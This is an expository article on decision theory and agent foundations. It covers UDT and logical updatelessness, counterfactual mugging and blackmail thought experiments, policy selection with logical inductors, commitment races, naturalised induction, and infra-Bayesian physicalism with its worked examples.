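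The original theory has trouble when copies of the agent must act differently. Suppose two copies receive the inputs 1 and 2, and they win a prize if one outputs A and the other B. The copy with input 1 can't tell which letter is better without knowing what the copy with input 2 does, and that copy has the same difficulty. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses outputs for all inputs together. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

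EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best policy f* before looking at its input, and then returns f*(X). In the example, f* might be "A on input 1, B on input 2", and both copies will pick the same policy as long as they break ties in the same way.

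M comes from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which supplies probabilities because the agent may be unable to work out exactly what follows from its output. Dai described logical uncertainty as an open problem and left the subroutine as a placeholder.

### Why binding oneself later is not enough

A CDT agent could try to get the benefits of UDT by rewriting itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. The agent would rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying, because its copy will inherit the change and each will get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. It would not make this change after the copying, because it would then treat the other agent's program as independent of its own.

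A CDT agent that can rewrite itself therefore fixes its behaviour only for predictions and copies that people make from then on. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the gap with two blackmail problems. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher who can predict the agent perfectly has a computer virus that, once released, would cost each of them at least 150 million dollars unless the agent pays 100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if the prediction is that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT pays, because paying 100 million is better than losing at least 150 million. A CDT agent that selects policies refuses, because a policy of refusing keeps the virus from being released.

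Retro Blackmail is the same except that the researcher predicts the agent from a copy of its original source code. The agent gets a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher has obtained the code but before the researcher decides. A CDT agent reasons about a commitment to refuse as follows:

1. The researcher's decision depends on what the copy of my original code would do, and my choice now has no effect on that copy.
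2. If the copy would commit to refusing, there will be no virus, and I gain nothing by committing.
3. If the copy would not commit, the virus will come, and a commitment to refuse will cost me 150 million instead of 100 million.
4. So I should not commit.

The copy reasons in the same way, so the researcher releases the virus and the agent pays. An agent certain that the virus was coming would even pay 49 million dollars to stop someone else from making it refuse to pay the researcher. Selecting policies doesn't help if the agent still evaluates them causally. The agent must also recognise, as FDT does, that the copy runs the same algorithm and will reach the same conclusion. UDT combines this idea with policy selection, so the agent and its copy both commit to refusing, and the researcher doesn't release the virus.

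### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for 100 dollars. If the digit had been odd, it would have given 10,000 dollars to an agent that would pay when the digit is even. If an agent hasn't calculated the digit and considers odd and even equally likely, its expected value for paying is 4,950 dollars, the same as with the coin.

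Nesov thought it shouldn't matter that the coin could have landed heads while the digit could not have been odd. The next digit is 5, so a predictor that uses it has to work out what the agent would have done if that digit had been even. Nesov's predictor does this by finding the part of the agent's code that calculates whether the digit is odd, replacing its answer with "even", and running the rest.

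One reader asked what the predictor should do if the same offer depended on whether 0 is even, since nobody can say what a program would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that facts like this affect more of the agent's reasoning, so the edit is harder but of the same kind. The reader's objection is a good one, because the result then depends on how the predictor chooses to make the edit. The problem is clearer if the predictor merely tells the agent that the digit is even, since anyone can run a program on a false input. Dai suggested another reason to pay. An agent that knows about the editing can't tell whether it is the original or the edited copy, so it should act as if it doesn't know the digit, even after calculating it.

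Readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) proposed using the length of proofs to predict what the agent would do. If the digit is odd, then "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" are both theorems, because anything follows from a falsehood. But if the agent's code contains an instruction to pay when the digit is even, the first theorem has a short proof, while proving the second requires a long calculation of the digit. The predictor could use the theorem with the shorter proof. This method fails when the digit is very easy to calculate.

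The 2012 post itself gives an argument for paying that avoids these puzzles about the predictor:

1. An agent has to write a program that will face the mugging in its place. The agent can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The agent will receive whatever the program earns.
2. The only thing the agent has to settle is whether the program pays when asked.
3. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins 10,000 dollars if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even.
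4. The agent considers odd and even equally likely, so it accepts the bet and writes a program that pays.

The program then pays despite having a proof that the digit is even. By then, the request looks like a demand for money because 2 + 2 = 4. If an agent should always act as it would have programmed a successor to act, it seems to need a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements, and it must keep caring about impossible worlds in proportion to those probabilities. Acting this way is called logical updatelessness.

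### When to choose

A logically updateless agent must choose its policy from some state of ignorance, and that state determines which bargains it accepts. An agent that could already calculate the digit when it wrote its successor would have told the successor to refuse.

Suppose the agent needs an hour to work out whether the predictor rewards agents that would pay or agents that would refuse, and a day to calculate the digit. At first the agent thinks the predictor is equally likely to reward either kind of agent, and the digit is equally likely to be even or odd. In fact the predictor rewards agents that would pay, and the digit is even. The table gives each policy's expected value in dollars at three times.

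| When it chooses | What it knows | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a minute | neither answer | 2,450 | 2,500 |
| After an hour | whom the predictor rewards | 4,950 | 0 |
| After a day | both answers | −100 | 0 |

The agent refuses to pay if it chooses after a minute of calculation, because it knows too little, or after a day, because it knows the digit. It pays only if it chooses at a time between these two.

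After a minute of thought, the agent could do better by choosing a policy that uses its later work, which is worth 4,975 dollars at that point. Under this policy, the agent finds out whom the predictor rewards, then pays if it rewards those who pay. But to choose the policy, the agent has to realise that one of the answers will help it respond well and that the other should not affect what it does. It may not know this after only a minute.

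The agent can't solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the digit, the agent has lost the benefit of committing, and if it doesn't, the agent needed an earlier rule for ignoring the digit.

### Why the Bayesian version does not carry over

With a physical coin, an agent does best to choose its policy before observing anything. Its Bayesian prior already contains every possibility and what each observation would show, so it loses nothing by choosing early. Demski and Garrabrant consider reliance on such a prior the main limit of UDT. A real agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes, and its earlier self couldn't have planned for them.

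Logic makes this harder because a coherent prior is already certain that the digit is even. A prior that treats both answers as open has to include inconsistent theories. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt to grade such theories. Each theory assigns true or false to every sentence, and its quality is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. Consistent theories have a quality of 1, and a sentence gets the quality of the best theory in which it is true. The attempt ran into trouble when the predictor needed to know what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different, because a grade for each sentence doesn't determine that.

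Learning a theorem also differs from seeing a coin land, as a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explained using UDT's fixed collection of possible worlds. An agent that makes an observation learns where it is in the collection, but the worlds and the value of each policy across them stay the same. If it learns a theorem, it can discover that some of the worlds were never possible, and it then has to revalue every policy. The commenter concluded that the agent should probably refuse to pay. Another reader saw no difference, and gave the example of a safe that contains an ordinary fact about the world and that the agent can open only by solving a mathematical problem. The agent's ignorance of what is in the safe feels just like its ignorance of the solution.

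Even choosing a policy requires calculation, and every calculation reveals logical facts. As Demski puts it in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. Proof-based UDT escapes this problem only because its halting oracle does all the computation in one step.

An agent also has far too many policies to compare. With two actions and ten yes-or-no observations, it can see 1,024 different sequences, so it has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or more than 10³⁰⁸. If the policy also has to specify how to respond to the results of the agent's own reasoning, the number is larger.

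### Choosing with an early stage of a logical inductor

Researchers have tried to approximate logical updatelessness with a logical inductor. *Predictable Exploration* sketches the idea and calls it a "hackish version" of the real thing. Demski developed it in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). To make decision n, the agent does the following:

1. Run the inductor to an early day f(n), which comes well before day n.
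2. Use the prices on that day to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that reads the inductor's later prices and returns an action.
3. Pick the best policy, run the inductor on to day n, and do what the policy prescribes for the prices it then finds.

The early prices determine how the agent will use the later ones. In the mugging, the agent learns to pay if the inductor can't calculate the digit on day f(n). It also learns to take the ten-dollar bill in the five-and-ten problem, because it tries out policies in a way that the early inductor can't predict. In the Evidential Blackmail problem, it learns to refuse, since neither policy changes the chance of a scandal.

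Demski also applied the method to Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can run the predictor's program to see the prediction before choosing. An agent that decides after seeing the prediction takes both boxes, whatever the prediction is. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. With a small enough f(n), the agent chooses its policy before it can work out the prediction, and the predictor has enough computing power to reproduce that choice. The agent therefore adopts a policy of taking only the opaque box, and the predictor fills that box.

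The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must grow slowly. Suppose one policy is worth 10 and a thousand others are worth 5, and the early estimates can be wrong by up to 6. Some of the thousand may then look worth 11, and the agent will pick one of those. If the list grows slowly enough, traders can find groups of overpriced policies and bet against them, which corrects the estimates.

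The method doesn't solve Troll Bridge. However slowly f grows, the early inductor eventually finds the argument against crossing, and the agent no longer chooses to cross. Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick" because nothing in it determines f. If f grows more slowly, the agent can ignore easier calculations, but it takes longer to reach sensible policies. In one of his examples, someone builds an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. To handle this case, the agent has to choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists.

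In the comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could decide on an even earlier day, f(f(n)), how to use day f(n). The agent would then have to trust a still more ignorant version of itself, and someone would still have to pick f. Another commenter said that an AI that ignores too much could give up control to beings we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little could miss chances to cooperate.

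Dai's UDT 2 lets the agent decide how long to think before it settles on a policy. This works only if the agent's early beliefs are good enough for it to recognise that they are unreliable and that it should wait. Logical induction doesn't guarantee that they will be.

### Races to commit

Committing early is most useful against agents that respond to what they see. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose going straight while the other swerves is worth 1, swerving alone −1, both swerving 0, and a crash −10. A driver who visibly commits to going straight wins against anyone who sees the commitment and responds optimally.

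Now suppose both drivers are updateless. Before learning anything about the other, each thinks a commitment has a 95% chance of making the other swerve. Committing is then worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45. If each driver expects 0 without a commitment, both commit, and they crash. More thought might have warned them, but thinking about the other driver is also a way of learning what that driver will do. The result is what Demski describes as "a race to make the most uninformed decision", in which each driver commits early for fear of learning that the other won't swerve and having to give way.

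He thinks agents normally reach an equilibrium by learning about each other, in real or imagined games, but UDT tells them to choose before they learn. A common veil of ignorance wouldn't help them coordinate either, because agents that know nothing about each other have no reason to start from the same prior.

### Whether updatelessness is worth having

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, agrees in the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs if it only wants to do as well as possible according to a given prior. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with a bad prior and fail to coordinate with others. He sees a basic conflict between learning facts to use them and ignoring them to keep a commitment.

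Some defenders of updatelessness reply that it never requires an agent to avoid information. An agent that has already chosen to pay can calculate the digit and pay anyway. This is right once the agent has a good policy, but the agent still needs a way to find one without first learning the facts that the policy shouldn't depend on.

In 2019, Demski still thought that agents should be updateless about ordinary facts, but he doubted that they should be updateless about logic. He was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently, because he didn't expect a clean division between them. He suggested that an agent might instead have no fixed prior and learn from experience when to act as UDT would.

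In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai writes that he is no longer sure UDT is even on the right track. He considers it unclear how to make logical updatelessness work, and he lists other problems that UDT revealed. In one, a population of mostly UDT agents includes a few CDT agents that nobody can identify. Suppose 10% use CDT, and the agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, with the same payoffs as the twins. The UDT agents cooperate, because most of their opponents reason as they do, and they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

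Another problem on Dai's list is that UDT assumes the agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so the agent can treat the connection between its choice and another agent's as a well-defined mathematical question. People have no such description of themselves. Even if an agent has one, its designers must translate their preferences about the physical world into preferences about how a program runs. Dai had already called that translation a major open problem in his original post.

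## Locating the agent in a physical model of the world

An agent that knows its own source code may still not know where in the world that code is running. A physical theory describes particles, fields or, in a toy universe, the cells of a grid, whereas decision theory works with observations and actions. To test a physical theory, an agent has to work out what it would see if the theory were true. Naturalised induction is the problem of learning about the world when the learner is part of it.

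*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) uses the term "bridge hypothesis" for a guess about how physical states correspond to an agent's experiences. Suppose an agent thinks it is a cell in a grid, and it sees a series of colours. If it assumes that each colour always stands for the same kind of neighbouring cell, it needs complicated laws to explain how the cells change. If it instead assumes that grey cells to the north look black, the laws are simpler but the bridge hypothesis is more complicated. Both guesses can fit everything it has seen and still predict different colours next. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* points out that an agent that can die also needs a bridge hypothesis that covers the physical states in which it experiences nothing.

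AIXI doesn't face this problem, because its hypotheses are programs that predict its percepts directly. If the best program simulates physics, it must also contain code that finds AIXI's camera in the simulation and reads off the pixels. The bridge is then an implicit part of the program and adds to its length.

### The cost of a hidden bridge

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, argue that this extra length matters. They think the code for the bridge is probably longer than the laws of physics, which is awkward for an agent that favours short programs because it expects the world to be simple. A defender of AIXI can reply that a thousand extra bits cause only a limited number of extra wrong predictions. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners can do much worse. For example, an agent guessing a password of n binary digits may need 2ⁿ attempts, and each extra digit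 doubles that number.

A hidden bridge also makes strange hypotheses look reasonable. Suppose someone throws a towel over AIXI's camera and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics continues as usual unless all the pixels are black, in which case a constant of nature doubles. This takes only slightly more code than ordinary physics, because "all the pixels are black" is easy to state in terms of percepts. In terms of particles, the same exception would need a long description of one particular camera, so a physicist would dismiss it.

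A Cartesian agent also cannot favour a theory for explaining why the agent exists. People accept the theory of evolution partly because it explains where they came from, and they use it to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so it has no such fact to explain.

### Which agents count as you

Caspar Oesterheld argues in *Naturalized induction* that CDT and EDT both need to solve this problem. He begins with an easy case, in which an agent considers five worlds equally likely and then makes an observation. Two of the worlds contain no agents, and a third contains no agent that makes this observation. The agent rules out these three and gives each of the other two a probability of 1/2.

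In harder cases, the agent has to decide which physical processes count as itself. Oesterheld illustrates this with two problems:

- **One Button Per Agent.** Two similar agents with the same utility function each have a button. The first agent's button creates 1 unit of utility and the second agent's button destroys 50. You know that the first agent is you.
- **One Button Per World.** The two agents live in different possible worlds, only one of which is real. The buttons have the same effects, and you know that the agent in the first world is you.

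The advice depends on whether the second agent counts as you too:

| | Second agent counts as you | Second agent doesn't count as you |
|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | CDT and EDT: don't press | CDT: press; EDT: don't press |
| One Button Per World | CDT and EDT: don't press | CDT and EDT: press |

In One Button Per Agent, if the second agent counts as you, you could be either agent. With even odds, the expected value of pressing under CDT is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5. If the second agent doesn't count as you, you must be the first, so pressing gains 1 and is the better choice under CDT. Under EDT, not pressing is better in both cases if the agents always choose alike, because pressing would bring a total of 1 − 50 = −49. This holds even with a weak correlation, as long as your pressing raises the probability that the other agent presses by more than two percentage points.

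In One Button Per World, EDT's recommendation also depends on which agents count as you. If both do and the worlds are equally likely, pressing is again worth −24.5. But if only the first agent counts, your existence proves the first world is real. The dangerous button then doesn't exist, so pressing is the right choice under both theories.

Oesterheld suspects that there is no fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a given algorithm, because he sees no way to test such a claim. MacAskill raised the same doubt about FDT. Oesterheld considers a practical test, on which a process implements a program to the extent that the process's results correlate with the program's output. But this test can't distinguish two sorting methods that turn every list into the same sorted list by quite different steps, and he thinks an agent running one might have very different experiences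 from an agent running the other.

### Reasoning as a non-physical copy

In his proposal, the agent adds an imaginary, non-physical copy of itself to every world-model and reasons as if it were certain of being that copy. The copy has no physical effects, but its choices correlate with those of similar agents in the world, so the agent can apply EDT without deciding which of those agents it is. In One Button Per Agent, it doesn't press, because its pressing would correlate with both agents pressing. CDT can't use this method without a new definition of causation, because a CDT agent with no effects would be indifferent between all its actions.

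The agent pays in counterfactual mugging without rewriting itself. However, it also ignores the evidence of its own existence. It never presses the button in One Button Per World, even if the second world obviously contains nothing that runs its program, because it never rules that world out. Oesterheld finds this counterintuitive and isn't sure what to make of the proposal, which also shares EDT's trouble with the five-and-ten problem.

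Wei Dai replied that the original UDT already avoided bridge hypotheses in this way. He had intended UDT as a variant of EDT, and he asked what the more complex proposal added. Oesterheld answered that UDT depends on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" module, whereas his version should be easy to define formally. He also doesn't accept the usual objections to ordinary EDT, so he had a different reason for departing from it.

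Another reader objected that if there is no fact about which algorithms exist, there is no fact about which agents exist either, and so no objectively correct decision theory. Oesterheld partly agreed and suggested that decision theories may resemble priors, axioms and ultimate goals, which nobody can justify from anything more basic. The reader replied that such starting points can be right or wrong about reality even if nobody can prove them.

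### Sets of probabilities

Kosoy and Appel want a theory in which the agent can find itself in a physical description. They build it on infra-Bayesianism, their earlier theory for agents that can't fully describe their world. Filan (2022) interviewed Kosoy about both theories in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

Ordinary Bayesian learning can go wrong when no hypothesis is completely true. Suppose an agent sees a sequence of binary digits. In truth, digits in even positions are 1 three quarters of the time, and digits in odd positions are always 1. The agent has two hypotheses:

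- A: even digits are 1 three quarters of the time, and odd digits are like tosses of a fair coin.
- B: even digits are like tosses of a fair coin, and odd digits are always 1.

A is right about the even digits. But each pair of digits multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.75 if the even digit is 1, and by 0.25 if it is 0. The agent therefore becomes certain of B, and wrongly concludes that the even digits are unpredictable.

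An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be "even digits are 1 three quarters of the time, and odd digits may do anything". It is a set of probability distributions, one for each way the odd digits might behave. The set is convex, which means that it also contains every weighted average of its members. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members, a state called Knightian uncertainty. It judges a policy π by its worst case and chooses the policy with the highest value of

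min over μ in M(π) of E_μ(u)

where M(π) is the set of distributions that may hold if the agent follows π, and E_μ(u) is expected utility under the distribution μ. If the agent earns 1 for each even digit it guesses correctly, it can guess 1 every time and expect at least 0.75 per guess, whatever the odd digits do. For this guarantee, the true distribution only has to be somewhere in the set.

An agent that only discards the possibilities ruled out by each observation could abandon its original plan, because the worst case might change. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping the value of the discarded possibilities. Suppose a coin pays 10 on heads, and the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. After tails, a continuation worth v scores 0.7v + 3 if that probability is 0.3 and 0.4v + 6 if it is 0.6, where the 3 and the 6 come from the payment on heads. The agent would have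 calculated the same scores before the toss, so it still prefers the same plan.

### Newcomb's problem with an uncertain predictor

Kosoy argues that Newcomb's problem is always too large for the agent to model completely. The predictor simulates the agent, so the agent can't also simulate the predictor. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead use a partial description of how the prediction depends on its policy.

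Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, programmed an infra-Bayesian agent for a small version of the problem. The transparent box holds 1 dollar, and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor has accuracy α and reads the agent's policy, which may be to one-box with some probability p. It predicts one-boxing with probability

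q = pα + (1 − p)(1 − α)

and the agent expects 10q + (1 − p) dollars. With an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 dollars and two-boxing earns 2. One-boxing is better whenever the accuracy is above 0.55, and the programmed agent one-boxes in those cases.

This experiment doesn't test the worst-case rule, because the agent knew the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its policy. Any theory that compares policies using the same formula would give the same answer. The rule matters if the agent knows only that the accuracy is between 0.8 and 0.99. One-boxing then earns at least 8 dollars, while two-boxing could earn as little as 10 × 0.01 + 1 = 1.10 dollars, so the agent one-boxes without needing a probability for each level of accuracy. If it knows only that the predictor is at least as good as chance, the most it can guarantee is 5.50 dollars, by one-boxing half the time.

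### What caution costs

Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on a choice between two arms of a gambling machine. The better arm pays 1 with probability 0.7, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to its world being risky, whereas each Bayesian agent started with a probability for this.

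When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a median regret of about 610 relative to an agent that knew which world it was in. The infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Aryal and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept. It handles only small problems in which the state never changes, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

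An agent that follows the worst-case rule can sometimes still profit from a favourable world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider an agent that learns which of several partial descriptions are true. For example, "the digits may be anything" and "digits in even positions are usually 1" can both be true, and the second supports a better guarantee. An agent with low regret in their sense eventually earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee that any true description supports.

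Their models suit a robot that can predict how objects will move but not how people will behave. In one class of problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so the average regret per attempt approaches zero. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match in general.

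### Finding a program in the physical world

The agents in these results still have fixed observations and actions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism drops this assumption by replacing the question "What will I observe?" with "On which inputs is the world running my program?" Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of a list of programs. The belief has to be joint because the physical state and the outputs are connected. For example, if someone runs a program on a computer, the number on the screen depends on what the program outputs.

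One can test whether a world is running a program by supposing first that the program outputs 0, then that it outputs 1, and comparing the resulting physical states. If the states are the same, they give no evidence that the program is running. If they are completely different, the program is running. Suppose a lamp is red with probability 0.8 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1, and is otherwise green. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for red and 0.2 for green, so the program is running with probability at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A machine that shows the program's output 60% of the time and otherwise picks a colour at random would produce these probabilities.

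To suppose that the output is 0, the agent keeps only the distributions in its set that assign probability zero to an output of 1. This gives a kind of logical counterfactual, but it works only if the agent hasn't already settled the output. In the comments on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy says that the test makes little sense with ordinary Bayesian beliefs, because it implies that nearly every program is always running. An agent certain that 2 + 2 = 4 has no other answer to suppose, so every world passes the test for running "2 + 2". The agent must also leave its own future actions unsettled, much as an agent with the chicken rule must not be able to prove what it will do.

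The agent can now look for itself in the physical world, using quining to refer to its own program. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that its program raises its left hand on seeing a red room, then that it raises its right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, that world is running the program on that input, so the agent exists there and sees a red room. The agent needs no separate bridge hypothesis, and it no longer thinks that putting a towel over its camera is likely to change the laws of physics.

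The test also changes how we should read Oesterheld's cases, because we now need to ask whether the second agent's behaviour would differ if your program's output did. If it would, pressing your button means that both agents press, so you shouldn't press. The number of copies doesn't matter in itself. Kosoy asks whether a computer that performs every step twice, to guard against errors, contains one copy of a program or two. She thinks the question has no good answer, so in her theory it matters only whether the program is running on a given input.

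This doesn't fully answer Oesterheld's doubt, because the result depends on the hypothesis as well as on the physical world. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that a fact the agent is sure of automatically counts as one that the world has computed. They suggest that the result may still be objective in a sense, because the agent is part of the world and its knowledge is a physical fact.

### Logical uncertainty and false memories

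The same joint belief covers logical uncertainty. If an agent hasn't worked out what a program returns, its set includes distributions for each possible answer. When the agent runs the program on a computer and reads the screen, it learns about both the computer and mathematics. Some programs never finish, but the agent can safely imagine an output for them because no evidence will ever contradict it.

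Kosoy says physicalism adds little to the treatment of logical uncertainty itself, which comes from infra-Bayesianism and from giving the agent a computer to experiment with. Logical induction specifies how beliefs about unproved statements should develop, whereas physicalism leaves most of this to the agent's prior. Kosoy and Appel want a prior that favours simple hypotheses, but they haven't defined one.

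To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its program follows that policy wherever the world runs it. Taken literally, this would prevent the agent from learning, because it could never trust its memories when someone might be running its program with false ones. Kosoy and Appel's definition, which they call tentative, therefore applies the supposition only to histories the agent could have reached step by step, with the world running its program at each earlier step. It also requires that the agent's computer has given correct answers throughout.

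### Preferences about computations

A physicalist agent can care about things it never observes, but only by caring about which programs run and what they output. An agent that wants paperclips has to want the world to run computations that describe paperclips. A perfect simulation of a paperclip is therefore as good to it as a real one, a consequence Kosoy accepts.

The original theory also has a more troubling restriction, the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. Suppose an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Seeing one room must be at least as good as seeing neither, and seeing both must be at least as good as seeing one. The agent can't prefer that a program not run, even if the program is a person in agony. A selfish agent can't consider anything worse than its own death, and no agent can consider anything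 worse than the destruction of the universe.

The restriction follows from the worst-case rule, because the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running. A more detailed description of the world might always show that it is, perhaps in processes smaller than any physicists know of. If the agent disliked the program, the worst case would always be that it was running, and nothing the agent did could change that.

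Kosoy later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel had suggested that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that those who seem to prefer death to suffering may give some probability to an afterlife. They also considered accepting the restriction, or changing the mathematics so that the agent assumes as few programs are running as possible. They rejected the last option because it would conflict with how an agent's beliefs should change as it learns more, and they expected this to damage its ability to learn.

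*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), by Marcus Ogren, takes a version of that option, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. His rule starts from the possibilities in which the physical world reveals as little as possible about programs' outputs. An agent can then believe that a program isn't running and can prefer that it not run.

The new rule gives up the principle that learning more should never add possibilities. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, there is only one possible physical state, and the agent knows nothing about how the output and the state are related. Under the new rule, the agent is confident that nothing physical depends on the output. If it then learns that the output is 0, it concludes that the physical world does reflect this fact, a possibility it had excluded. The original rule allows from the start both that the physical world reflects the output and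 that it doesn't.

Ogren considers the lack of a theory of learning the biggest remaining gap. Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds in 2025 for agents whose rewards depend on their own actions and observations, but nobody has extended these bounds to physicalist agents. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy said the simplest result she expected was that if a harmless experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start.
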